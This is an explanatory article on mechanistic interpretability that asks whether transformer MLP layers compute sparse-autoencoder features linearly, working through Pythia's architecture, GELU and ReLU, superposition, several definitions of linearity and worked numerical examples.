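# Are features computed linearly across the MLP layers of transformers?

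## What are features, and what does an MLP layer do to them?

Transformers are the neural networks behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what those numbers represent and how the network computes them. Much of their work uses features, which are recurring properties of the text, such as "this token is an apostrophe". Each feature corresponds to a direction in the vector space.

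Every block contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each vector. In 2023, an experiment on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, found that a linear map predicted most of the features coming out of the layer almost as well as a small neural network did. This is surprising because a nonlinear function would be expected to make the outgoing features depend on the incoming ones in complicated ways. If most features are close to weighted sums of earlier ones, a researcher could explain each of them with a list of weights, without having to analyze the nonlinear function.

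### One token's path through a block

In "the river bank", the word "bank" enters the model as a vector that depends on the word alone. In Pythia-70M this vector has 512 numbers and passes through six blocks (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). It is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, where each component reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds the result back.

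In the standard layout a block does this twice. Attention comes first. It compares the vector at one position with those at earlier positions and copies over information from the relevant ones, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the fact that "river" stands just before it. The MLP layer comes second, and it treats every position separately, by the same rule. With h for the vector that enters the block, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the two steps in this form:

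h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since each step only adds, the stream after any block equals the initial vector plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have written so far. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that the stream is linear in these contributions but not in its own earlier values. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at an early block, the later stream does not simply shift by v, because every later layer receives a different input and writes a different contribution.

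The note attributes this mainly to the activation function inside the MLP, which the next part describes, and to layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before a layer reads it, by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Leaving aside some learned constants, it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so doubling the input does not double the output. Formulas often omit it. Barez and colleagues do so on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it amounts to division by a single number plus operations that one can fold into neighbouring matrices, but that number changes from token to token.

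Pythia models do not follow the standard layout. Biderman and colleagues ran attention and the MLP in parallel at every size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula appears in Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, which describes a larger model of the same architecture:

h_new = h + Attn(LN1(h)) + MLP(LN2(h))

Here LN1 and LN2 are two layer normalisations. The attention and MLP layers both read the same h, and the block adds their outputs together. The motive was efficiency, and Black and colleagues cite a 15% gain in training throughput seen with an earlier code base. In a Pythia model, "before the MLP" therefore also means before that block's attention. If the attention in block 3 first brings "river" to the position of "bank", the MLP in block 3 cannot use it, and the earliest MLP that can is the one in block 4.

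### Inside the MLP layer

The MLP layer in its classical form is a short formula:

MLP(x) = W2·σ(W1·x + b1) + b2

The matrix W1 has one row for each hidden neuron, and there are usually far more hidden neurons than entries in x. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, using the weights in its row, and adds its own constant from b1. The activation function σ then acts on each sum separately. W2 converts the neuron values back into a vector as wide as the residual stream, and b2 adds a constant to each entry.

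Two choices of σ matter here. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It works as a smoothed ReLU. Far from zero the two functions nearly coincide, while close to zero GELU bends gradually and dips slightly below the axis:

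| x | ReLU(x) | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 |

Pythia's MLP has this classical form, with GELU as σ and the constants b1 and b2 (*ClusterFusion++*, 2026).

Without σ the layer would be pointless. Multiplying out the brackets gives

W2·(W1·x + b1) + b2 = (W2·W1)·x + (W2·b1 + b2)

and the product W2·W1 is itself just a matrix. The two maps collapse into a single matrix and a single constant vector, however many hidden neurons lie between them. The same would happen to any stack of such layers, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that a classifier without activation functions would be no more than a deep linear one.

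A single neuron can show what σ adds. Suppose it has two inputs, a weight of 1 on each, a constant of −1.5, and ReLU as its activation function. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0. When both are 1, it computes ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5. A weighted sum can't do this, because if it gives 0 for each input alone, it must also give 0 for the two together.

Many newer models have a different MLP. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit, compares the Pythia block with that of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Llama runs attention and the MLP one after the other, has no learned constants in its MLP, and uses a gated design, in which the layer multiplies two projections of its input entry by entry. Barez and colleagues also note mixture-of-experts designs, such as that of DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying projections of the input together adds another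 source of nonlinearity, so results from Pythia do not automatically extend to these models.

### Why single neurons are poor units of analysis

Most hidden neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Running the model on a large body of text and labelling each neuron by the tokens that make it fire therefore rarely works. The label for this neuron would have to list all three things, and a reader could not tell from the neuron's value at a given token which of them was present.

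The most common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do this when features are absent often enough. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, placed them at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

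The trick works far better in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. Sparsity limits interference because, if each feature is absent from most tokens, overlapping features seldom appear together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint signals.

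It is less certain how far this explains real language models. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A label for a single neuron is unreliable whatever makes neurons polysemantic.

The case against treating single coordinates as features is even stronger in the residual stream. In the hidden layer of an MLP, σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain, for word embeddings, that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that read them, and obtain an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The MLP layer's output is in the same space as the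 residual stream, so researchers have to search for directions to find features there.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for this search. It is a small separate network which learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In work with SAEs a feature is one direction in that dictionary, and the feature's activation is the non-negative number that tells how strongly it is present at a token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, among other places. Theirs consist of two steps:

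c = ReLU(M·x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Mᵀ·c  (decoder)

Each row of M is one feature, a direction of length 1. The encoder measures how far x points along each direction, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. This gives c, the list of feature activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both steps, though many SAEs use a separate matrix for each.

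In a toy example with three features in two dimensions, the feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), b is zero, and x is (−1.0, 1.5). The encoder's dot products of x with these directions are −1.0, 1.8 and −0.6. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so c = (0, 1.8, 0). The decoder returns 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.08, 1.44), which is close to x. So x, a pair of numbers with no obvious meaning, can be read as feature 2 present with strength 1.8.

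The same dictionary fails when features are active together. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, so that x = (0.8, 1.6). The encoder outputs 0.8 for each, less than half the true value, because the two directions point partly against each other. Directions can overlap much less in 512 dimensions than in this two-dimensional example, but the method still depends on few features being active at a time.

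Training therefore has two aims, which the loss function combines:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(sum of the activations in c)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. In the first toy case above, it equals 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds 0.0018 when α = 0.001. It sums the activations instead of counting the active features because a count stays constant under small changes to the weights and so can't guide training. Because the sum penalises large activations more, the SAE tends to underestimate the strength of features, which Barez and colleagues describe as shrinkage.

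The resulting features are easier to interpret than neurons, though not uniformly so. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on apostrophes, and removing it from the stream mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". They also had GPT-4 describe many features, then scored each description by how well predictions based on it correlated with the feature's real activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A feature described as the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one described as legal terms and court references scored 0.19. On average, the SAE features scored higher than the original coordinates and the other decompositions tested, but their advantage shrank towards the last layer.

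### From input features to output features

Two SAEs around one MLP layer make it possible to ask what the layer does to features. The first SAE reads the residual stream before the MLP, and its features are the input features. The second reads the vector that the MLP produces, before the block adds it to the stream, and its features are the output features. Let f be the list of input feature activations at a token and g the list of output feature activations at the same token. Since the MLP treats each position separately, no other token enters the calculation. The path from f to g then runs through four operations:

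1. The decoder of the first SAE, with matrix D, rebuilds the stream vector: x ≈ D·f.
2. The MLP layer transforms it: y = W2·GELU(W1·x + b1) + b2.
3. The encoder of the second SAE, with matrix E and constants e, takes weighted sums of the entries of y: E·y + e.
4. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves g.

In a single line, this is

g ≈ ReLU(E·(W2·GELU(W1·D·f + b1) + b2) + e)

Neighbouring matrices merge, just as they did in the MLP without σ. Writing A for W1·D, B for E·W2 and k for the constant E·b2 + e shortens the path to

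g ≈ ReLU(B·GELU(A·f + b1) + k)

The ≈ sign reflects two simplifications. The real MLP takes x itself as input, including whatever the first SAE failed to reconstruct. If that SAE takes the raw stream as input, as the term "residual stream" implies, the approximation also leaves out Pythia's layer normalisation, which comes between operations 1 and 2 and divides by a number that varies from token to token.

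Even the simplified path contains two nonlinear steps. GELU transforms each hidden neuron's value before B mixes the neurons, and ReLU then sets any negative results to zero. A linear prediction of an output feature instead just multiplies each input feature's activation by a weight and adds up the results, using the same weights for every token.

Using SAEs doesn't make such a prediction likely to succeed either. SAEs are based on the assumption that the network stores features by combining them linearly into a vector, but Elhage and colleagues state that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the model's input. Without the GELU and ReLU, the path would reduce to the matrix E·W2·W1·D plus a constant, and a weighted sum would be the obvious way to predict g. Because both are present, it is puzzling that a weighted sum comes close for any large share of the output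 features.

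## What would it mean for a feature to be computed linearly?

The claim that an MLP layer computes a feature linearly could mean at least five things, which differ in strength and each need their own test. In the table below, f1 to fn are the input feature activations at one token, and g is the activation of one output feature at the same token.

| Claim | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | g ≈ w1·f1 + … + wn·fn, with the same weights on every token | Fit the weights on some tokens and check the error on others, including tokens with unusual combinations of features |
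| Weighted sum with a threshold | g ≈ ReLU(w1·f1 + … + wn·fn + c), or the same with JumpReLU | Plot g against the weighted sum and look for a flat stretch at zero, then one straight rising line |
| Linearity in each input separately | g ≈ p + q·fj, where p and q may depend on the other input features | Vary fj over its usual range, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the graph is straight |
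| Local linearity | g ≈ g(u) + J1·(f1 − u1) + … + Jn·(fn − un), for inputs close to u | Change the inputs slightly and compare, then increase the change until the formula fails |
| Linear predictability | The average of (g − w1·f1 − … − wn·fn)² over a body of text is small | Measure the average error on text that played no part in the fit |

"Linearly computed", without qualification, means computed as a fixed weighted sum of other features. For example, if g = 0.5·f1 + 0.2·f2, then raising f1 by 1 raises g by 0.5 on every token, whatever else is present.

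This is often slightly too strict for SAE features, because their activations can't fall below zero. If g = f1 − f2, then on a token where only f2 is active, with strength 1, the sum is −1 but the SAE's ReLU returns 0. Adding a threshold to the formula fixes this. JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU, leaves values above a cutoff unchanged and sets all others to zero. With a cutoff of 2, it turns 1.9 into 0 and keeps 2.1 at 2.1, whereas ReLU(x − 2) would turn 2.1 into 0.1.

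When a formula includes a threshold, its meaning can also depend on how strong the features usually are. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, the 2023 blog post that reported the Pythia-70M experiment, gives ReLU(2.1·f1 + 1.5·f2 − 4) as an example of what a hidden neuron might compute. If both features usually have strength 1.5 when active, neither reaches the threshold of 4 alone, since they contribute 3.15 and 2.25, but together they exceed it and the neuron outputs 1.4. The neuron then computes "f1 and f2". If the usual strength is 3, each feature passes the threshold alone, and the same weights compute something closer to "f1 or f2".

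Local linearity is a much weaker claim, because every smooth function is locally linear. GELU has the value 0 and the slope 0.5 at x = 0, so its local linear approximation there is 0.5·x. This approximation is close at x = 0.1, where it gives 0.050 and GELU gives 0.054, but poor at x = 3, where it gives 1.5 and GELU gives 2.996. Local linearity is therefore informative only if we know how far from the starting point the approximation remains good.

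Linear predictability has almost the same formula as a fixed weighted sum, but it only requires a small average error on ordinary text, and the weights need not reflect what causes the output. Suppose two input features, f1 and f2, always fire together with equal strength, and the MLP computes an output feature g from f1 alone, so that g = f1. Then f1, f2 and 0.5·f1 + 0.5·f2 all predict g with zero error, but only the first correctly predicts that removing f2 from the residual stream would leave g unchanged. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* describes its results as correlational and names gradients and causal interventions as ways to find out which features affect each other.

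### The product of two features

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested linearity in each input feature separately on Pythia models. They took the input feature activations at a real token, varied one while holding the rest fixed, and recorded how one output feature responded. In a related check, they lowered the input activation by 1, a large step given the median activation of 2.5, and compared the change in the output with the slope.

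An output feature could pass both checks perfectly and still not be a weighted sum. One example is g = a·b, where a and b are input feature activations. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, this is logical AND. When a = b = 2.5, g is 6.25 and its slope with respect to a is b, or 2.5. Lowering a by 1 gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, a drop of 2.5, as the slope predicts. The graph of g against either input is a straight line with the other held fixed.

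As with the two-input neuron in the previous section, no fixed weights can reproduce this function, because a weighted sum that gives 0 for each feature alone also gives 0 for the two together, not 6.25.

Changing both inputs at once exposes the problem. If a and b both fall from 2.5 to 1.5, the two slopes together predict a drop of 5, but the product falls from 6.25 to 2.25, a drop of 4. A general version of this check uses four measurements:

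g(a, b) − g(a − 1, b) − g(a, b − 1) + g(a − 1, b − 1)

The result is zero for any weighted sum, with or without an added constant, but for the product it is 6.25 − 3.75 − 3.75 + 2.25 = 1. A nonzero result means that the effect of one feature depends on the other.

If g is linear in each input feature separately, and each slope is the same in every context, then g is a fixed weighted sum of the features plus a constant. We can show this by starting with all input features at zero and switching them on one at a time. If the slope for feature j is always wj, switching it on adds wj·fj, regardless of which features are already on. Once all the features are on, g equals the sum of these terms plus its starting value. A researcher who has run the one-at-a-time test therefore still has to compare slopes across tokens. In the product example, the slope for a equals b, so it is 2.5 on one token and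 could be 0 or 4 on the next.

The difference between the two claims grows quickly with the number of inputs. A weighted sum of 32 input features has 32 weights, while a function that is linear in each of the 32 inputs separately can have more than 4 billion coefficients, one for every combination of inputs.

### Exact linearity with weights that change

A network can also be exactly linear at every single input without being linearly computed. The simplest cases are ReLU networks with no learned constants. Two hidden neurons are enough for an example:

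g = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

When a is larger than b, the second neuron is off and g = a − b, a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. When b is larger, the first neuron is off and the weights are −1 and 1. So g is exactly a weighted sum of a and b at every input, but the weights depend on the input. Over all inputs, g = |a − b|. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, this is XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. XOR is the textbook example of a function that a weighted sum cannot compute.

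Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) used the general form of this property in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. For a given input y, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so the entire network reduces to a matrix and f(y) = A_y·y, where A_y depends on y. If the layers have constants, the formula gains an added vector that also depends on y. Mohan and colleagues trained networks without constants to remove noise from images, and they inspected the rows of A_y, which give the weights for computing each output pixel from the noisy ones. In smooth regions the weights averaged over many neighbouring pixels, while near an edge they avoided averaging across it. For each image, the output was exactly a matrix times the noisy pixels, but the matrix itself depended nonlinearly on the image.

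Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended the method to whole transformers, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. These models do not use plain ReLU, but Golden wrote each of their nonlinear operations as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. He ran a model on a text, froze every A(x) at its value from that run, and computed the matrices that then map the input vectors to the output. He calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. For Qwen 3 14B and the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", they reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), includes models of up to 70 billion parameters, with larger errors because of lower numerical precision.

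GELU itself shows what freezing does. Since GELU(x) = x·Φ(x) and Φ(1) = 0.841, freezing Φ at x = 1 leaves the linear function 0.841·x:

| x | GELU(x) | Frozen at x = 1 | Local linear approximation at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 1.1 | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.683 | 1.925 |

The frozen function has the right value at x = 1 but the wrong slope, 0.841 instead of 1.083, so even a short distance away it is less accurate than the local linear approximation. Golden says explicitly that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which he computed it, so every new text requires a new one.

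The tiny error is therefore not evidence of a fixed weighted sum. For any function and any single nonzero input, some set of weights gives the correct output. If the input is x and the output is y, the weights y·x/‖x‖² always work. For example, if x = (3, 4) and y = 10, the weights are (1.2, 1.6), and 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Golden's matrices are interesting for their content. A few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and in later layers many of these correspond to relevant words such as "bridge" and "highway". In a pilot test, he computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and applied them to the text "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden reports only one such example for each of three models, but these results suggest that the matrices capture something about a text's meaning.

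An intermediate option is to allow several matrices, but not a new one for every input. A preliminary update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, replaces an MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each transform is a fixed matrix, and only a few are active at a time. The function |a − b| would need two, one for a > b and one for b > a. Such a model is easier to describe than one with unlimited matrices, but the description must still explain when each transform is active.

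### Features that never fire together

Fixed weights can fit a nonlinear function perfectly if the data lack the inputs that would reveal the nonlinearity. Suppose that each input feature j is either off, with activation 0, or on, with a fixed activation sj, and that no two features are on at the same token. Let G be any function of the features that is zero when all of them are off. Then some weighted sum of the features equals G on every token in the data.

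To prove this, let Gj be the value of G when only feature j is on, and let the weight wj be Gj/sj. At most one feature is on at any token. If none is on, both G and the weighted sum are zero. If feature j is on, G equals Gj, and so does the weighted sum, since wj·sj = Gj.

For two features with strength 1, three different functions are indistinguishable in such data:

| a | b | a OR b | a XOR b | a + b |
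|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

They differ only in the last row. If that row never occurs, a linear connector fits XOR without error. Testing the connector on new text of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because that row is missing there too.

One output feature in the Pythia-70M experiment comes close to this situation. It is modelled as a weighted sum of three input features, which fire on the tokens "former", "old" and "young". *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* interprets the sum as a weighted logical OR. A token can't be two of these words, so if each feature fires only on its own word, no two of them fire on the same token. The good fit would then be compatible with OR, XOR and true addition.

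Real features do not meet the conditions of the proof exactly, because their activations vary in strength and they overlap. The variation in strength makes a test possible even without overlap. If feature a takes the values 1, 2 and 3 while all other features are off, a linearly computed output must grow in proportion, for example as 0.5, 1 and 1.5. An output that grows as 1, 4 and 9 is not computed linearly. The SAEs of Farnik and colleagues keep 32 features active at each token, so the data also contain a great many combinations of features.

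Any particular combination may still be rare. On Pythia-70M, those SAEs have 32 × 512 = 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. A token with 32 active features contains 496 pairs. If all pairs were equally common, each would occur about once in 270,000 tokens. But some pairs are far more common than others, and many presumably never occur.

Rare overlaps also have little effect on an average error. Suppose the true function is XOR, a and b each fire alone on 5% of tokens, and they fire together on 0.1%. The predictor a + b is wrong only when both fire, because it gives 2 instead of 0, a squared error of 4. Averaged over all tokens, its squared error is 0.004, compared with 0.1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. The linear predictor removes 96% of the error even though it is wrong about how the two features interact.

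A good linear fit is therefore evidence only about the feature combinations and strengths that occur often enough in the data to affect the error. To learn about the others, a researcher has to collect tokens on which specific features overlap, or edit the activations to make them overlap.

### Linear computation and linear representation

Linear computation is easy to confuse with linear representation, a better-known idea. Linear representation is the assumption behind SAEs that the vector at one point in the network is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its activation. Linear computation is about how the feature activations at one point depend on those at an earlier point.

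A feature can be represented linearly without being computed linearly, and vice versa. Suppose an MLP uses the two neurons from the XOR example to write |a − b|·d to its output, where d is a fixed direction. The new feature is represented linearly because its activation scales d, even though the MLP computes it nonlinearly.

Days of the week illustrate the opposite case. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a rotation by one seventh of a turn takes each day to the next. A rotation is a linear map, so one fixed matrix could compute "tomorrow" from "today", although no single direction represents the day.

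Whether a circle counts as a failure of linear representation depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) points out that Elhage and colleagues' definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim requires that combining features corresponds to adding their vectors and that a stronger feature corresponds to a longer vector. A feature that occupies a circle can meet both requirements even though it isn't one-dimensional. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as several related claims.

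Evidence for linear representation therefore doesn't establish how an MLP computes its output. For example, adding a vector to the residual stream can often steer a model's behaviour. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the added vector, so *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects the explanation, sometimes given by researchers, that steering works because the architecture is linear. The paper treats the success of steering as an empirical result that needs its own evidence.

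Linear computation is connected to linear representation because testing for it has to start from a list of features. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. They illustrate why the definition matters with a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers that read a property from a network's internal vectors, distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. The probes reached 99% when distinguishing the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and which colour moves next, so it can be worked out from those two facts but not from a weighted sum of them.

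The same applies to connectors between SAE features. XOR is not a weighted sum of a and b. But if the first SAE also has a feature c, which is 1 when a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, then XOR equals a + b − 2c on every row of the table. The output feature is now linearly computed from a, b and c, even though the MLP has not changed. The number of linearly computed features in a layer therefore depends on the pair of SAEs as well as the model.

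## How can a nonlinear MLP produce linearly computed features?

An activation function can be more or less nonlinear in practice, depending on its inputs. A ReLU neuron whose input is positive on every token passes that input on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero, so both compute linear functions. GELU is nearly linear when its inputs are all far above zero or all far below it. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), a study of the vectors inside transformers, pointed out that a trained MLP layer could in principle be close to linear, depending on its weights.

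The constants in b1 can move a neuron's input into the range where GELU is nearly linear. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) uses the approximation GELU(N + x) − N ≈ x, which holds for large N. With N = 5 and x = −1, the left side is −1.0001. A neuron with a constant of 5 therefore outputs approximately x + 5 when x is small, and b2 can remove the 5.

Neurons that switch between on and off can also contribute to linearly computed features, for several reasons.

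### The linear half of ReLU and GELU

Both activation functions split exactly into a linear part and an even part, which has the same value for z and −z:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

GELU(z) = z/2 + E(z), where E(z) = z·(Φ(z) − ½)

For z = 3, the two parts of ReLU are 1.5 and 1.5. For z = −3, they are −1.5 and 1.5, which cancel. Inserting the split for GELU into the formula for the MLP layer gives

MLP(x) = ½·W2·W1·x + W2·E(W1·x + b1) + constant

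Every layer of this type therefore contains a fixed linear map, ½·W2·W1. That doesn't make the layer approximately linear, because the even part of the activation function can be as large as the linear part. In ReLU, the two parts, x/2 and |x|/2, have the same magnitude at every input.

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, used the split to study whether an MLP could take over the job of the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past the layer. Reversing the sign of a neuron's input leaves the even part alone and reverses the linear part. Subtracting one version from the other therefore gives

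σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

for both ReLU and GELU. Two hidden neurons that read the same direction with opposite signs, and write with opposite signs, compute an exactly linear function together. With 2d neurons in such pairs, a layer can apply any linear map to a stream of width d, and hidden layers usually have 4d neurons.

The architecture thus allows exactly linear features, but arbitrary weights almost never produce them this way. Mijoski and Karbevski proved that a ReLU or GELU layer can absorb its skip connection without extra neurons only if its weights satisfy d² equations, and almost no weights do. Their proof covers layers without the constants b1 and b2, whereas Pythia's layers include them. An approximately linear feature requires much less than this exact cancellation.

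### The best straight line through a neuron

How well a straight line approximates a neuron depends on how the neuron's input varies. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the polynomials that approximate an MLP with the least mean squared error when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The simplest case is a line fitted to one ReLU neuron whose input z has mean m and variance 1.

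The least-squares slope is the covariance of ReLU(z) and z, divided by the variance of z. When z is normally distributed, this ratio equals the average slope of the activation function (Stein's lemma). ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the average is the probability that z is positive, Φ(m).

The line's output has variance Φ(m)², since z has variance 1. Dividing this by the variance of ReLU(z) gives the share of variance that the line explains. With φ(m) for the height of the standard normal curve at m, the necessary averages are

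E[ReLU(z)] = m·Φ(m) + φ(m)

E[ReLU(z)²] = (m² + 1)·Φ(m) + m·φ(m)

and the variance of ReLU(z) is the second minus the square of the first. For m = 0, this is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The slope is 0.5, so the line explains 0.25/0.341, or 73%.

The table gives the results for other means. The GELU column uses the same method, with numerical integration where m is not zero.

| Mean of z | Share of inputs above zero | Variance explained, ReLU | Variance explained, GELU |
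|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 8% |

Rarely active neurons are therefore the strongly nonlinear ones. For GELU at m = −2, the best-fit line even slopes slightly downward, because most inputs fall where the function dips below zero.

But these neurons also vary less. The variance that the line leaves unexplained in a ReLU neuron is 0.091 at m = 0 and 0.005 at m = −2. A rarely active neuron therefore adds little to the layer's average error unless W2 gives it large weights. An output feature that depends mainly on such neurons can be strongly nonlinear even when a linear map fits the layer as a whole quite well.

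Under the same assumption, the best linear fit to the whole layer has the matrix W2·D·W1, where D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's average slope. If every neuron's input has mean zero, these slopes are all ½, and the matrix is the ½·W2·W1 from the exact split.

Belrose and Rigg tested their linear and quadratic approximations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Even so, the linear fit captured directions that the network relied on. When they removed the ten of 784 input directions that the linear fit used, the network's accuracy fell to about chance, although a person could still read the digits.

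They measured these fits on artificial data from a mixture of normal distributions that imitated MNIST, and did not fit any transformers. The normal distribution is also a questionable model for the input of a neuron that responds to sparse features. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 2 on the 2% of tokens where a feature is present and −2 on the rest. The neuron is rarely active, but its output is exactly 2·f, where f is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

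SAEs can make such cases more common, because the ReLU in the encoder makes an input feature's activation a nonlinear function of the stream vector. If a hidden neuron has the same input direction and threshold as the encoder has for that feature, its output is proportional to the feature's activation, even though both are nonlinear in the stream vector. A linear connector can therefore fit some output features that no linear map from the stream vector could fit.

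### Features spread over many neurons

A feature that affects many neurons only slightly might avoid the nonlinearity. The blog post *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes this argument, which had troubled its author during earlier work on SAEs. SAE features in an MLP's hidden layer seem to be spread over many neurons, so each feature changes each neuron's input only a little, and GELU is almost linear over such small changes. Since an MLP computes new things at its nonlinearity, the author inferred that the important computation couldn't happen in these features, and that researchers would need to bring individual neurons back into the analysis.

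The post illustrates this with 100 neurons. One feature corresponds to a single neuron. Another is spread equally over all of them, so its direction has length 1 and 0.1 in every entry. With strength a, the second feature changes each neuron's input by a/10. Reading the output along the same direction multiplies each neuron's value by 0.1 and adds the results. For n neurons, this gives

output = √n·GELU(a/√n)

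| Strength a | One neuron | Spread over 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000 | −1.587 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.460 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 8.413 |

For strengths between −1 and 1, the response of the spread-out feature is close to the straight line a/2. At strengths of −10 and 10, each neuron receives −1 or 1, and the response is ten times that of a single neuron at −1 or 1. Over this wider range, the response is as nonlinear as a single neuron's between −1 and 1.

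This is why the author abandoned the inference. The informal argument rested on the implicit assumption that recovering the nonlinearity would require scaling the feature up by n, or 100 in this example, but the actual factor is √n, or 10. A network can scale up several spread-out features by this much as long as few of them are active at once. The argument still describes a way for features to be computed linearly, but whether it applies depends on how strong the features are.

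This effect also depends on GELU curving smoothly near zero. For ReLU, √n·ReLU(a/√n) equals ReLU(a) for every n, so spreading a feature over more neurons makes no difference. A small change in a ReLU neuron's input has a linear effect only if something else, such as a constant or another feature, keeps that input away from zero.

The signs of the entries also matter. If half of the 100 entries are 0.1 and half are −0.1, the even parts of GELU cancel and the output is exactly a/2 at any strength. A feature with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative entries has a nearly linear response along its own direction. According to the post, most directions in a high-dimensional space have this balance, so features that make new information available should be skewed towards one sign.

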